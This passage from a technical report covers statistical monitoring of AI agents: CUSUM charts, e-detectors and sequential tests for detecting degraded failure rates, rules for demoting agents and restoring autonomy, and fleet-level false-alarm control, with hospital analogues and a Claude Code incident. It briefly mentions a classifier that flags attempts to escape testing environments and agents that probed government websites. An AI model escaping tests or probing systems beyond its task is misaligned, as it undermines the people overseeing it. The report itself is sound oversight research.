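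The failure rate may therefore vary from task to task and depend on earlier outcomes, as long as it never exceeds the ceiling. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose chances of winning changed with form and injuries. They assumed only that the team's expected points difference in a game was at most −1 before any improvement, and that no game would be won or lost by more than 80 points, so they did not have to model these changes. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 games (more than 10 seasons), the e-detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

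The ceiling can also differ between tasks. If the supervisor uses each task's predicted failure rate as its p0, and sets λ for that task's degraded rate, e becomes the likelihood ratio of the risk-adjusted CUSUM. The threshold can then stay fixed, and the ARL is at least A for any mix of tasks, provided the predictions aren't too low.

Bursts of failures still break the guarantee. In the example with bursts of three, the probability of another failure after the first is 100%, far above a 2% ceiling. As with a CUSUM, the supervisor has to pool failures with a common cause before using an e-detector.

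### What the guarantee costs

If a healthy agent's failures are independent and occur at exactly 2%, an e-detector with A = 4,500 has an actual ARL of about 7,700 tasks. A threshold of about 2,600 would have been enough for an ARL of 4,500. Using the higher threshold adds only about six tasks to the detection delay, while Lorden's guaranteed threshold adds roughly 40 to a CUSUM's. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form when the supervisor can't calibrate the threshold.

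They also give an upper limit on the average delay if outcomes after the change are independent:

ln A/KL + V/KL² + 1,

where V is the variance of ln e at the degraded rate. For the running example this is about 137 tasks, and the actual delay is roughly half of that.

Setting a cautiously high ceiling on the baseline error rate slows detection. Suppose the supervisor sets p0 at 3.6%, the upper end of the interval from the 500-task trial. An agent whose failure rate has risen to 10% then gives 0.040 units of evidence per task instead of 0.084, so detection takes about twice as long. However, the false-alarm guarantee holds for any true baseline up to 3.6%, and if the true baseline is 2%, false alarms are much rarer than the guarantee requires.

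If the degraded rate is unknown, the supervisor can run several e-detectors with different values of λ and raise an alarm when their average reaches A. Shin and colleagues prove that the average keeps the guarantee, and warn that the maximum of the e-detectors generally doesn't. With three e-detectors, the average reaches A by the time the best one reaches 3A, which adds at most about ln 3/0.084 = 13 tasks to the delay for a rise to 10%.

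### Which changes an e-detector can find

The Ramdas paper that proposed limiting the chance of a false alarm within the first n tasks to n/ARL also establishes which changes are detectable under that limit. It assumes that outcomes are independent, with one distribution before the change and another after. To detect a change, the supervisor needs a list of patterns in short blocks of tasks, such as "at least two failures in five tasks". For every possible degraded agent, at least one pattern must be more probable than it is for any healthy agent.

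With a ceiling of 2%, the pattern "the task fails" is enough, because failure is more probable at every rate above 2% than at any rate up to it. If the supervisor counts every rate up to 5% as healthy and every rate above 4% as degraded, no list of patterns is enough, because an agent that fails 4.5% of its tasks belongs to both groups. For a fixed ceiling, Ramdas's results also imply that when false alarms are very rare, a single e-detector can achieve approximately the shortest possible delay, to first order, at every degraded rate.

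In a slightly stronger version of the limit, n can be a stopping point that someone chooses while watching the data. As Ramdas summarises it, *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) shows that every rule that satisfies this version can be expressed as an e-detector, so considering only e-detectors doesn't exclude any better rule that satisfies it.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes the ceiling. Its method calculates an e-detector for every possible constant failure rate and raises an alarm only when the smallest e-detector reaches A. At that point, no single failure rate fits the whole record well. Suppose an agent fails 2% of its first 1,000 tasks and then 10% of the next 150. The first 1,000 tasks are evidence against a constant rate of 10%, and the next 150 are evidence against 2%.

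The ARL is at least A for any baseline. If the healthy period is long enough, the delay is, to a first approximation, (ln A)/KL, the same as with a known baseline. But the healthy rate has to be constant, whereas Shin and colleagues allow it to vary below the ceiling. A harder mix of tasks would count as a change, and so would an improvement. Like a self-starting chart, the method can't detect that an agent was degraded from the start.

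Saha and Ramdas also offer a version that limits the total probability of ever raising a false alarm, which an ordinary CUSUM can't do, but its detection delay grows with the length of the healthy period. After 1,000 healthy tasks, the leading term alone adds ln(1,000)/0.084, or about 80 tasks.

Another version applies when the chance of failure depends on whether the previous task failed. The supervisor doesn't have to know the failure probabilities after a success and after a failure in advance. If a healthy agent's failures tend to come in bursts, this version treats the bursts as normal, and the alarm responds to a change in how often they begin or how long they last.

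## Turning an alarm into a demotion and restoring autonomy

A needless demotion wastes people's time on approvals, while a late one lets a degraded agent make more errors. The supervisor can estimate both losses on a common scale and choose the alarm threshold that minimizes their total.

### Letting costs choose the threshold

For any rule with a known ARL and detection delay,

cost per task ≈ (cost of a false demotion)/ARL + (changes per task) × (cost of an error) × (p1 − p0) × delay.

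The first term divides the loss from each false demotion by the number of tasks between false alarms. In the second term, (p1 − p0) × delay is the number of extra errors the agent makes before the alarm.

Suppose an agent degrades once per 5,000 tasks and a false demotion costs 40 units, in money or staff time. The table uses the run lengths from the section on thresholds.

| Rule | Cost of false demotions per task | Total if an error costs 50 | Total if an error costs 1,000 |
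|---|---|---|---|
| First error | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| CUSUM, h = 20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| CUSUM, h = 39 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| CUSUM, h = 58 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

Of the four rules, h = 58 gives the lowest loss when each error counts as a loss of less than about 120 units, h = 39 does between about 120 and 630, and h = 20 does between about 630 and 3,300. The first-error rule is best only above about 3,300 units, or 80 times the loss from a false demotion.

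The supervisor can also calculate the best ARL directly. Raising the ARL by 1% saves about 1% of the cost of false demotions and adds about 0.01/KL tasks to the delay. The saving equals the added cost when

ARL ≈ (cost of a false demotion) × KL / (changes per task × cost of an error × (p1 − p0)).

This gives about 4,200 tasks if the loss from an error is 50 units and about 210 if it is 1,000, close to the ARLs of the best-performing charts. Demotion should therefore be quick where errors do serious harm and reverting to human approval is easy. An agent that sends payments needs a low threshold, especially if someone is available to approve them, but the threshold can be higher for an agent that drafts internal summaries.

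The threshold that minimizes total loss can still produce mostly false demotions. If run lengths and the times between changes are both roughly exponential, the share of alarms that are false is 1/(1 + changes per task × ARL). With one change per 5,000 tasks, that is 96% for h = 20 and 53% for h = 58. People who see 24 false demotions for each real one, as at h = 20, may conclude that the monitor is broken, so the supervisor should tell them in advance that faster detection brings more false alarms.

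The cost estimates don't need to be precise. The chart with h = 39 costs about 37% more than the best of the four when an error costs 50 units, and only 16% more when an error costs 1,000.

### What the formula leaves out

Industrial engineers have used cost models like this since Duncan's work in 1956. The usual version, by Lorenzen and Vance (1986), also includes the costs of inspection, of finding and repairing the fault, and of stopping production meanwhile. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) keeps those costs and has a separate term for the cost of searching for a cause when there is none. A repair costs the same whatever the threshold, so leaving it out doesn't affect which threshold is best. The cost of checking matters if the supervisor is also deciding how many tasks to check.

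The formula also computes costs as if the chart were at its starting value when the agent degrades. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017), in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts*, compared Lorenzen and Vance's formula with simulated costs for EWMA charts in 36 test cases. The results differed by up to 20%, generally more for charts with longer memories. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi say the same problem affects CUSUM but give no figures. They suggest simulating whole cycles, from a healthy start to a completed repair, and found that 10,000 cycles were accurate enough.

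A more serious omission is that errors can compound. If an agent writes a wrong price into a database that later tasks use, the tenth task after the change does more damage than the first. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes Poor's solution for costs that grow by a constant factor β with each further observation of delay. The supervisor adds ln β to every weight in the CUSUM. If each task of delay costs 1% more than the one before, a failure adds 1.619 instead of 1.609 and a success subtracts 0.075 instead of 0.085. About 21 successes then cancel a failure, instead of 19, and the supervisor needs to recalculate the threshold.

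The formula also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. This is reasonable for wrong dates and misspelt names, but the average harm per error is a poor guide for an agent that occasionally deletes customer records.

### Severe errors

A severe, irreversible error should lead to immediate suspension, whatever the chart shows. One such error would often barely move the chart. Suppose a healthy agent makes one per 10,000 tasks and a degraded agent makes one per 1,000. A single error then multiplies the odds of degradation by 10. If the supervisor initially put the probability of degradation at 1%, it rises to about 9%, so the agent has probably not degraded.

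The reasons to suspend the agent are the size of the harm and the need to find the cause. Until someone has investigated, the supervisor can't rule out that the next similar request will trigger the same error. If a repeat would do 100,000 units of harm and has a 1% chance of happening during the investigation, leaving the agent running does 1,000 units of harm on average, compared with 40 for a needless suspension.

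Hospitals work on the same principle. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, defines a sentinel event in its *Sentinel Event Policy and Procedures* as a patient safety event that causes death, severe harm or permanent harm. These events are called sentinel because they need "immediate investigation and response". The definition does not depend on how often they happen. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Sentinel Event* (2016), the Commission's alerts also cover incidents that only risked serious injury, and the goal is often to find root causes.

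Near misses should count for agents too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. A single flag is enough to block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

The supervisor should list the severe errors before the agent starts work, because it is easy to argue afterwards that an error was not so bad. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* offers a starting point. It classes financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible, and access to sensitive personal data or control of critical systems as high-stakes. An agent that sends messages all day can't stop after every clumsy one, so an error should probably count as severe only if the action was both irreversible and high-stakes.

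After a severe error, completing a run of tasks without errors is poor evidence that the agent is safe again. An agent that makes such an error once per 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of completing 100 tasks without another. Restoring its autonomy should therefore depend on a fix. OpenAI took this approach in September 2026, when it paused training of its latest models after its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

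### Graded responses

For ordinary errors, the supervisor can respond in steps, using only one CUSUM with two thresholds. When the CUSUM reaches 20, the supervisor checks more of the agent's work, and when it reaches 58, the agent loses its autonomy.

If the supervisor normally checks one task in five, a chart with h = 58 takes about 270 tasks to detect a rise in the failure rate to 10%. Detection takes roughly 150 tasks if the supervisor treats a sum of 20 as a warning and checks every task from then until the sum returns to zero. With a healthy agent, this extra checking starts about once per 1,000 tasks and lasts for about 50, so the average share of tasks checked rises only from 20% to about 23%. Fewer than one in 20 of a healthy agent's warnings leads to a false demotion.

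An intermediate step is to require approval only for irreversible actions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) lists similar options for a trading agent, ranging from smaller position limits through mandatory human approval to recommendations only. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role. In these terms, a demotion usually turns the user from an "observer" into an "approver".

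Demotion can also be limited to one kind of task. Weber and Taneja give an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill, so it can need approval for refunds while still changing addresses on its own. To decide whether a narrow demotion is enough, the supervisor can look at the failures since the CUSUM last left zero. If refunds are a fifth of the agent's tasks but account for five of the last six failures, chance is an unlikely explanation. If every kind of task were equally likely to fail, the probability that refunds would account for at least five of six failures would be only 0.16%. The probability that any one of five equally common kinds would do so would be 0.8%. If the failures are spread across all kinds, or follow a model update, the supervisor should demote the whole agent.

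A demotion also has to apply to work already under way. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets permission for an order, which then waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit. A system that checks permission only once will still send the order. Shajari's design gives each authorisation a version number and rejects any action whose number is out of date when the action would take effect.

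### What an alarm establishes

An alarm is evidence that the recorded failure rate has risen. At h = 58, about 82% of alarms are genuine if the agent degrades once per 1,000 tasks, and 47% if it degrades once per 5,000.

An alarm doesn't show why the error rate rose. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance for Amazon's cloud customers, warns that teams fix the wrong thing when they confuse three kinds of drift. The inputs may have changed, for example because users now send harder requests. The right answer to the same request may have changed, perhaps because the company has a new refund policy. Or the agent's output may have gotten worse.

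It makes sense to start with the explanations that are easiest to check. The supervisor can first rerun the judge on its fixed set of known cases, then look for a change in the mix of tasks or a shared outage, and then review the log of updates around the estimated change point. If the supervisor finds nothing, the alarm may be false, or the cause may be an unrecorded change, such as a provider's silent model update.

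The remedy depends on what caused the alarm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists recalibration, a narrower range of work, a new automatic check, a revised scoring guide and more human review. Demotion only limits the damage while someone finds out which of these the agent needs. Sometimes the agent should stay demoted even though nothing is wrong with it. Shajari points out that if an agent's trial covered only calm markets, the evidence that justified its autonomy no longer applies when markets are in turmoil.

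### Earning autonomy back

In approval mode, a person accepts or corrects every proposal, so each one produces a label before it can do harm. The supervisor can run an SPRT on these labels with the same weights as before. Each clean proposal slightly favours the healthy rate, and after about 35 in a row, the record is 20 times as probable at a 2% failure rate as at 10%. Each failure adds about 19 to the number of clean proposals needed to reach that ratio.

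A healthy agent reaches this point after 35/(0.98 − 0.02 × 19) = 58 proposals on average. A degraded agent has a 5% chance of ever reaching it. An upper limit is still useful because the supervisor can use it to decide when to stop waiting and look for a fix. The sum rises 39 points above its start for at most 4% of healthy agents, so an agent that reaches that level is almost certainly degraded or has had very bad luck.

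Factories have long used a simpler test. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes Harold Dodge's plan CSP-1, in which an inspector examines every unit until a set number in a row are good, then examines only a sample. The inspector returns to full inspection after one defect in the sample. Under CSP-2, a variant in an ASTM standard, full inspection resumes only when two defects come too close together.

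Requiring 35 clean proposals in a row is easy to explain, and a healthy agent passes after about 51 proposals on average, slightly sooner than with the SPRT. But each failure restarts the count, and earlier failures no longer matter, so a degraded agent needs only one lucky streak to pass. It would always regain its autonomy eventually, after about 390 proposals on average.

The SPRT's 20-to-1 evidence may not be enough either. Suppose 82% of alarms are genuine and nobody has repaired anything. The odds that the agent is degraded start at 4.5 to 1, and passing the test lowers them to about 1 to 4.4, so nearly one in five agents that pass would still be degraded. To reduce that share to 5%, the supervisor needs about 52 clean proposals in a row instead of 35. If only 47% of alarms are genuine, 35 are enough.

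The calculation also assumes that the approver catches every failure. If they catch 60%, a degraded agent appears to fail 6% of the time and a healthy one 1.2%. Thirty-five clean proposals then give odds of less than 6 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 takes 60 clean proposals. Planted errors are a good way to check the approver's sensitivity before relying on the result.

A stricter test for restoring autonomy raises the cost of each false demotion. If each approval costs 0.7 units, 58 approvals cost about 40 units, the figure used in the cost model. Requiring twice as much evidence, in log units, would double that cost and therefore the best ARL.

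### Separate limits for demotion and return

The supervisor should set separate limits for demoting an agent and restoring its autonomy. With a single limit, an agent near it would keep losing and regaining its autonomy. Separate limits prevent this, but two agents with the same recent record may have different levels of autonomy because one of them was demoted earlier.

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated such a rule in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*. It gives an agent a readiness score and one of six levels of authority. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one interval, the agent's level is lowered immediately. The agent rises one level only after its score stays clearly above the current level's upper edge for three consecutive readings. Requiring four readings instead of two lengthened recovery from 9.5 to 11.7 intervals, while changing the size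 of the drop that triggers demotion had no effect. The supervisor could therefore adjust the two limits separately.

In the simulation, the demotion rule also responded poorly to gradual declines. After a sudden decline, agents held more authority than their score justified for less than one of the 20 intervals. When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 intervals, they held excess authority for 16 to 19 of the 20, because no single drop was large enough to trigger a demotion. A symmetric rule, which lowered the level after three consecutive low readings, took about 10 intervals in both cases. Shihab and colleagues suggest combining the two triggers but have not tested this, and they used synthetic scores rather than scores from real agents. A CUSUM is less prone to this problem because it accumulates evidence from small drops.

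Demotion and promotion can also differ in who decides. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes a design in which a reduction in autonomy needs nobody's permission and can apply to part of the work, while a person must authorise every promotion. This is sensible, since an automatic demotion at 3 a.m. does less harm than an automatic promotion. But the paper calls the design a bet that can fail if operators become complacent, and an approver who has just clicked "accept" 35 times may well approve a promotion out of habit.

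### Restarting the chart

When the agent regains autonomy, the supervisor needs to reset the chart's sum, because if it were still near the threshold, the next ordinary failure would demote the agent again. The sum usually restarts at zero, but *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012) cites a suggestion by Lucas and Crosier to restart at half the threshold. The CUSUM plan in *7 CFR Part 42*, a US inspection rule for containers, also has a set starting value.

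This head start suits an agent that has just regained autonomy, because the repair may have failed. With h = 58, starting the sum at 29 instead of zero shortens the average detection delay from 54 tasks to 35 if the agent is still degraded. It shortens a healthy agent's ARL by only 4%, from about 4,500 tasks to 4,300. About 5% of healthy agents lose their autonomy again before the sum first returns to zero.

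Gandy and Lau prefer not to restart the chart after an alarm. They had hospitals in mind, which can't close whenever a chart raises an alarm. Their CUSUM can continue above the threshold, but only up to a cap, and the alarm lasts until the sum falls back below the threshold. In their example, a process was out of control from observation 20 to 60. The capped chart signalled from 33 to 66, while an uncapped chart kept signalling until 86. A chart that restarted at zero gave four separate alarms but didn't show when the problem had ended.

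The same problem arises when a restoration test continues across a repair. If a degraded agent makes 200 proposals in approval mode before anyone finds the fault, the test's sum rises by about 200 points, and the repaired agent needs about 390 proposals to pass. The supervisor can avoid this by starting a new test after each repair.

### A new baseline after a repair

A repaired agent is a new system, and its healthy failure rate may differ from the old agent's. If the repair leaves the rate at 3%, which the supervisor might find acceptable, a chart designed for 2% would raise an alarm about every 1,040 tasks instead of every 4,500. If the agent now fails only 0.5% of the time, the old chart would miss a fourfold rise to 2%.

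The US military standard *MIL-STD-1916* has a similar rule. Inspectors may begin sampling only when all units have the same configuration and come from stable production. They return to full inspection if the configuration changes or production stops for more than three operating days. Shajari likewise argues that an agent should not automatically keep its earlier authority after a relevant change to its model, prompt, tools or memory.

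The restoration test is too short to supply the new baseline, because 35 clean proposals are compatible with a failure rate of up to 8%. The supervisor can keep 2% as a provisional baseline, or as the ceiling of an e-detector, and continue labelling a sample of tasks until it has several hundred labels.

AWS recommends updating baselines every week for agents under active development and every month or longer for stable ones. It argues that normal behaviour changes over time, so a frozen baseline eventually flags every day as abnormal. But a rolling baseline also adjusts to a slow decline, which hides it. A safer compromise is to set a new baseline only after a known change, once someone has confirmed that the new failure rate is acceptable.

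### Fleets of agents

An ARL that suits one agent can produce a steady flow of false demotions in a fleet. Two hundred agents that each complete 50 tasks a day complete 10,000 in total. With an ARL of 4,500 tasks per agent, the fleet has about 2.2 false demotions a day. At 58 approvals per agent and six minutes per approval, restoring these agents takes about 13 hours of work.

This isn't necessarily a reason to change the threshold, because the cost per task and the number of errors each demotion prevents are the same for 200 agents as for one. The threshold should rise if the fleet has too few approvers or if people have begun to ignore alarms. An ARL of 100,000 tasks per agent would give one false demotion every 10 days across the fleet. Each agent's detection delay would rise from 54 tasks to about 90, which adds most of a day at 50 tasks a day.

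The supervisor may care more about the share of demotions that are false than about the number of false demotions. Halme and Koivunen note that separate ARLs control only the number. If each agent degrades once per 5,000 tasks, the fleet has two real changes a day alongside its two false alarms. Reducing the false share to 10% requires an ARL of 45,000 tasks, with a delay of about 81 tasks.

That calculation requires knowing how often agents degrade. Methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, can do without this. Gandy and Lau calculate a p-value for each chart, the probability that a healthy agent's CUSUM would be at least as high at that moment. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

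1. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k/N × q, where q is the false share the supervisor will accept.
3. Raise an alarm for the k agents with the smallest p-values.

With 200 agents and q = 10%, a lone suspicious agent needs a p-value of 0.0005 or lower, but if 10 agents look suspicious together, 0.005 is enough for each. In Gandy and Lau's simulations of 100 streams, the false share stayed below the 5% limit they had chosen.

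Their guarantee applies at any fixed time, such as every Monday at noon, but it doesn't cover a supervisor who acts at the first alarm. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that no method with a finite ARL can cover that case, because even if every agent is healthy, an alarm will eventually come and every change it reports will be false.

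They propose instead to let the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring, a measure they call "error over patience". Their procedure runs one e-detector for each of K agents and demotes the r agents with the highest values when all r values reach K/(αr). Setting α = q/H keeps the expected share of false demotions below q for any report within H tasks per agent, even if the supervisor chooses when to report after seeing the data. With 200 agents, q = 10% and H = 1,000, a single agent's value must reach 2 million for it to be demoted alone. If 20 agents show evidence together, each needs only 100,000, which shortens the delay by roughly 35 tasks.

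When a bad update degrades many agents at once, a pooled chart that takes every agent's outcomes in order can detect it quickly. If the chart is set to one false alarm a month (300,000 tasks), it needs about 100 tasks to detect a rise in the error rate to 10%. That takes a quarter of an hour if the fleet works around the clock, while separate charts for each agent, with h = 58, would take about a day.

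The pooled chart can hardly detect a fault in one agent, which would raise the fleet's failure rate only from 2% to 2.04%, so the supervisor needs both kinds of chart. Halme and Koivunen describe a compromise that adds up the separate CUSUM values and raises an alarm when their total is high. It works well even if the affected agents don't all degrade at the same moment. But like the pooled chart, it doesn't identify which agents have changed, and Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that finding them can take more evidence than raising a general alarm.

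Demoting the whole fleet may also be impossible. Approving 10,000 tasks a day at six minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. If the alarm follows an update, it is usually better to return every agent to the previous version. The supervisor can then reserve human approval for irreversible actions and test the new version on a few agents.

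## What monitoring has caught and missed in medicine and in AI agents

Hospitals used change-detection charts to monitor surgeons and wards long before AI agents existed, and medicine still has the fuller record. Its evidence ranges from simulations to a national alarm system whose alarms were followed up. The evidence for agents consists of a few incidents, a public tracker and some early experiments.

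### Simulated surgeons

Steiner and Woodall compared the CUSUM with the VLAD, the running total of expected minus observed deaths, in four scenarios, including the run of six deaths described earlier. They simulated 10,000 CUSUM charts per scenario, each with an ARL of roughly 1,300 patients, and took the VLAD results from an earlier simulation of the same scenarios. For the other three scenarios, the table gives the share of charts beyond their limit at a given patient.

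| Scenario | At patient | VLAD | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality stays at the expected 5% | 200 | 3% | 3% |
| Mortality is 2% instead of the expected 1% | 25 | 8% | 1% |
| The same | 200 | 21% | 32% |
| Mortality rises from 10% to 12.5% after patient 100 | 200 | 7% | 12% |

The VLAD leads early in the second scenario, probably because its limits start narrow. They widen as patients accumulate, which works against it later. The CUSUM does better in the long run, but only slightly when deaths are rare or the rise is small. After 200 patients, a surgeon with 2% mortality has lost four on average instead of the expected two, and two-thirds of the CUSUM charts are still below their limit.

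Steiner and Woodall would still show surgeons the VLAD, because it is easy to read, and run a CUSUM in the background to raise alarms. Their simulated patients all had the same risk, so the comparison does not test risk adjustment.

### A statewide heart-surgery registry

Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, tried a risk-adjusted SPRT on records of 23,020 coronary bypass operations in Massachusetts between January 2002 and September 2007. Between 1.4% and 2.2% of patients died within 30 days, which is close to the 2% failure rate of the healthy agent in the running example. They set the test to detect a doubling of the odds of death, with error risks of 5% and 10%, and restarted it for each hospital every year.

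The yardstick was the state's own annual list of hospitals with unexpectedly high mortality. It named one hospital in four different years and another in one year, which makes five cases among 83 hospital-years. The SPRT flagged all five, plus one hospital-year that the state had not listed. (The paper reports 79 correct negatives out of 80, but 83 minus five leaves 78. The false-positive rate is a little over 1% either way.)

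The main attraction of an automatic test was speed. It could have warned the first hospital within the year, whereas the state published the hospital's bad results between two and 2.75 years after the operations. The hospital later suspended its heart surgery programme while it made improvements, which in this report's terms was a very late demotion.

Detecting five out of five cases is weak evidence of a high detection rate. Even if the cases were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of 55%, and four of them came from one hospital. By Wald's approximation, a hospital with exactly doubled odds of death needs an average of about 320 operations to reach the upper limit, and the average hospital did about 280 a year. A test that restarts every January would often miss such a hospital, so the odds of death at the listed hospitals were probably more than doubled.

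The data were also cleaner than a live system would get, because state staff had already checked every bad outcome by hand. The SPRT was judged against the state's statistical analysis of the same deaths. Both analyses singled out the same hospitals, but neither established that their care was poor.

### Four alarms in a maternity unit

Sibanda and Sibanda used two charts to monitor births at Southmead Hospital in Bristol. They counted a birth as a failure if the baby's Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10, was below 7 at five minutes. The baseline failure rate was 0.44%. In 2005, 27 of the 4,028 births they monitored met this definition, about ten more than expected. Each chart raised two alarms.

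| Chart | Baseline | Alarms at birth number | Rate before each alarm | Rate after the second alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time mothers | 0.60% | 755 and 1,387 | 0.93% and 0.95% | 0.52% |
| Other mothers | 0.29% | 393 and 811 | 1.02% and 0.96% | 0.24% |

Sibanda and Sibanda chose low thresholds because they wanted to detect changes quickly, so four alarms in a year are weaker evidence of a change than they may seem. The ARLs were 1,730 births for first-time mothers and 3,500 for the others. At those settings, a unit that had not changed would raise 1.7 false alarms in such a year on average, and four or more about 10% of the time. The annual total is stronger evidence, since an unchanged unit would have 27 or more cases only about 2.5% of the time, but it isn't available until the year is over.

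Sibanda and Sibanda ran the charts on old records, so nobody could investigate the alarms at the time. Both rates were back below the baseline after the second alarm. If something had gone wrong in the unit, it seems to have stopped without anyone acting on a chart.

### What investigators found behind English hospital alerts

Since 2007, researchers at Imperial College London have run CUSUM charts of deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures at every general acute hospital trust in England (a trust runs one or more hospitals). When a chart crosses its threshold, they usually write to the trust's chief executive, and the regulator may ask the trust to explain. An early alert helped trigger an investigation that found severe failings in emergency care at Stafford Hospital.

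In *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) counted 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. They also read the regulator's files on 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The regulator had pursued 154 of these, and the trusts had reported explanations.

| Explanation | Share of the 154 alerts |
|---|---|
| Problems in care | 33% |
| Problems in care and in the coding of records | 36% |
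| Coding problems only | 14% |
| An unusual mix of patients, or nothing to improve | 13% |
| No review, or no cause stated | 4% |

Trusts found care that they could improve in 69% of cases, but thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes in only 25%.

It is hard to say which of these figures is the share of correct alarms. A reviewer who opens a couple of dozen patients' notes after an alarm will usually find something to criticise, and the study had no comparison group of trusts without alerts. Cecil and colleagues cite research that found avoidable deaths in every hospital it sampled. Oddly, trusts with repeated alerts for the same condition reported problems in care less often (52%) than trusts with a single alert (75%), although the numbers are small. The research group also runs the alert system, though it brought in two outside researchers.

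*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) estimates how many alerts chance would produce. Each chart has a 0.1% risk of a false alarm per year, so the 16,470 charts (122 for each of 135 trusts) raise about 16 false alarms a year. On this estimate, chance could account for up to 49 of the 255 alerts from 2011 to 2013, or 19%. False alarms add up in the same way for a supervisor monitoring a large fleet of agents.

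The alerts were also slow. The letter went out a median of 15 weeks after the deaths crossed the threshold, and the regulator's cases stayed open for another 23 weeks.

Mortality fell after an alert, but the fall began before the letter could have influenced most trusts. Deaths relative to the number expected had been rising by about 5% a month before the alert. Over the following nine months they fell by 61% according to the statistical model, and they were back to the expected level within 18 months. In the three months before an alert, the average trust had 3.8 deaths a month in the group concerned, where about two were expected. In the three months after it, the average was 2.5, and most trusts had not yet received the letter.

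Cecil and colleagues think some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves. Their other explanation is regression to the mean, because a chart signals after an unusually bad stretch and an ordinary stretch usually follows. The same will happen with agents. A healthy agent that sets off a false alarm with three failures in 21 tasks has a recent failure rate of 14%. Over its next 21 tasks it will average 2%, even if nobody intervenes. If the supervisor edits the prompt after the alarm, the edit will appear to have caused the improvement.

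### What carries over to agents

In about a quarter of the English cases, the trust found only coding errors, an unusual mix of patients or nothing at all. An agent's chart can have the same problems if the judge changes or the mix of tasks gets harder, and late verdicts also delay its signals.

The supervisor of an agent is better off in other respects. An agent that does 100 tasks a day completes as many tasks in three days as a Massachusetts hospital did bypass operations in a year. The supervisor can also run the old and new versions on the same task, a comparison that isn't possible in surgery.

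Agents are harder to monitor than surgeons for two reasons. Somebody has to judge whether an agent's work was acceptable, whereas people rarely dispute whether a patient died within 30 days. Surgeons also mostly decline one at a time, but copies of an agent share a model, a prompt and a harness, so one update can make all of them worse at once.

### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

In the spring of 2026, users complained for a month about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three separate changes in the product.

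| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| A prompt instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | The quality of its code fell |

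Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March. At first it found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. The changes also affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline.

Anthropic's tests had shown that lower reasoning effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, so the change was not really a failure of detection. The company judged the trade worthwhile, but many users disagreed. A chart can show that the error rate has risen, but it can't determine how many more errors are acceptable in exchange for faster answers.

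The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and daily use by staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week after the reports came in.

An overall error rate would also have diluted the bug's effect. Suppose a tenth of sessions are idle for that long. If their failure rate rises from 2% to 10%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.8%. A separate chart for those sessions would give nearly six times as much evidence from the same total number of sessions, but someone would have had to think of tracking them beforehand. Usage data might also have helped, because the bug forced the system to process old text again, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

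The prompt instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. It had passed several weeks of internal tests. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran broader evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the models then in use, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means three percentage points from a pass rate of about 60%, an evaluation needs roughly 4,200 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Small changes are also hard to detect in a stream of errors when failures are common. At one false alarm per 10,000 tasks, a CUSUM designed for each change takes about 240 tasks to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 5%, but about 1,160 to detect a rise from 40% to 43%.

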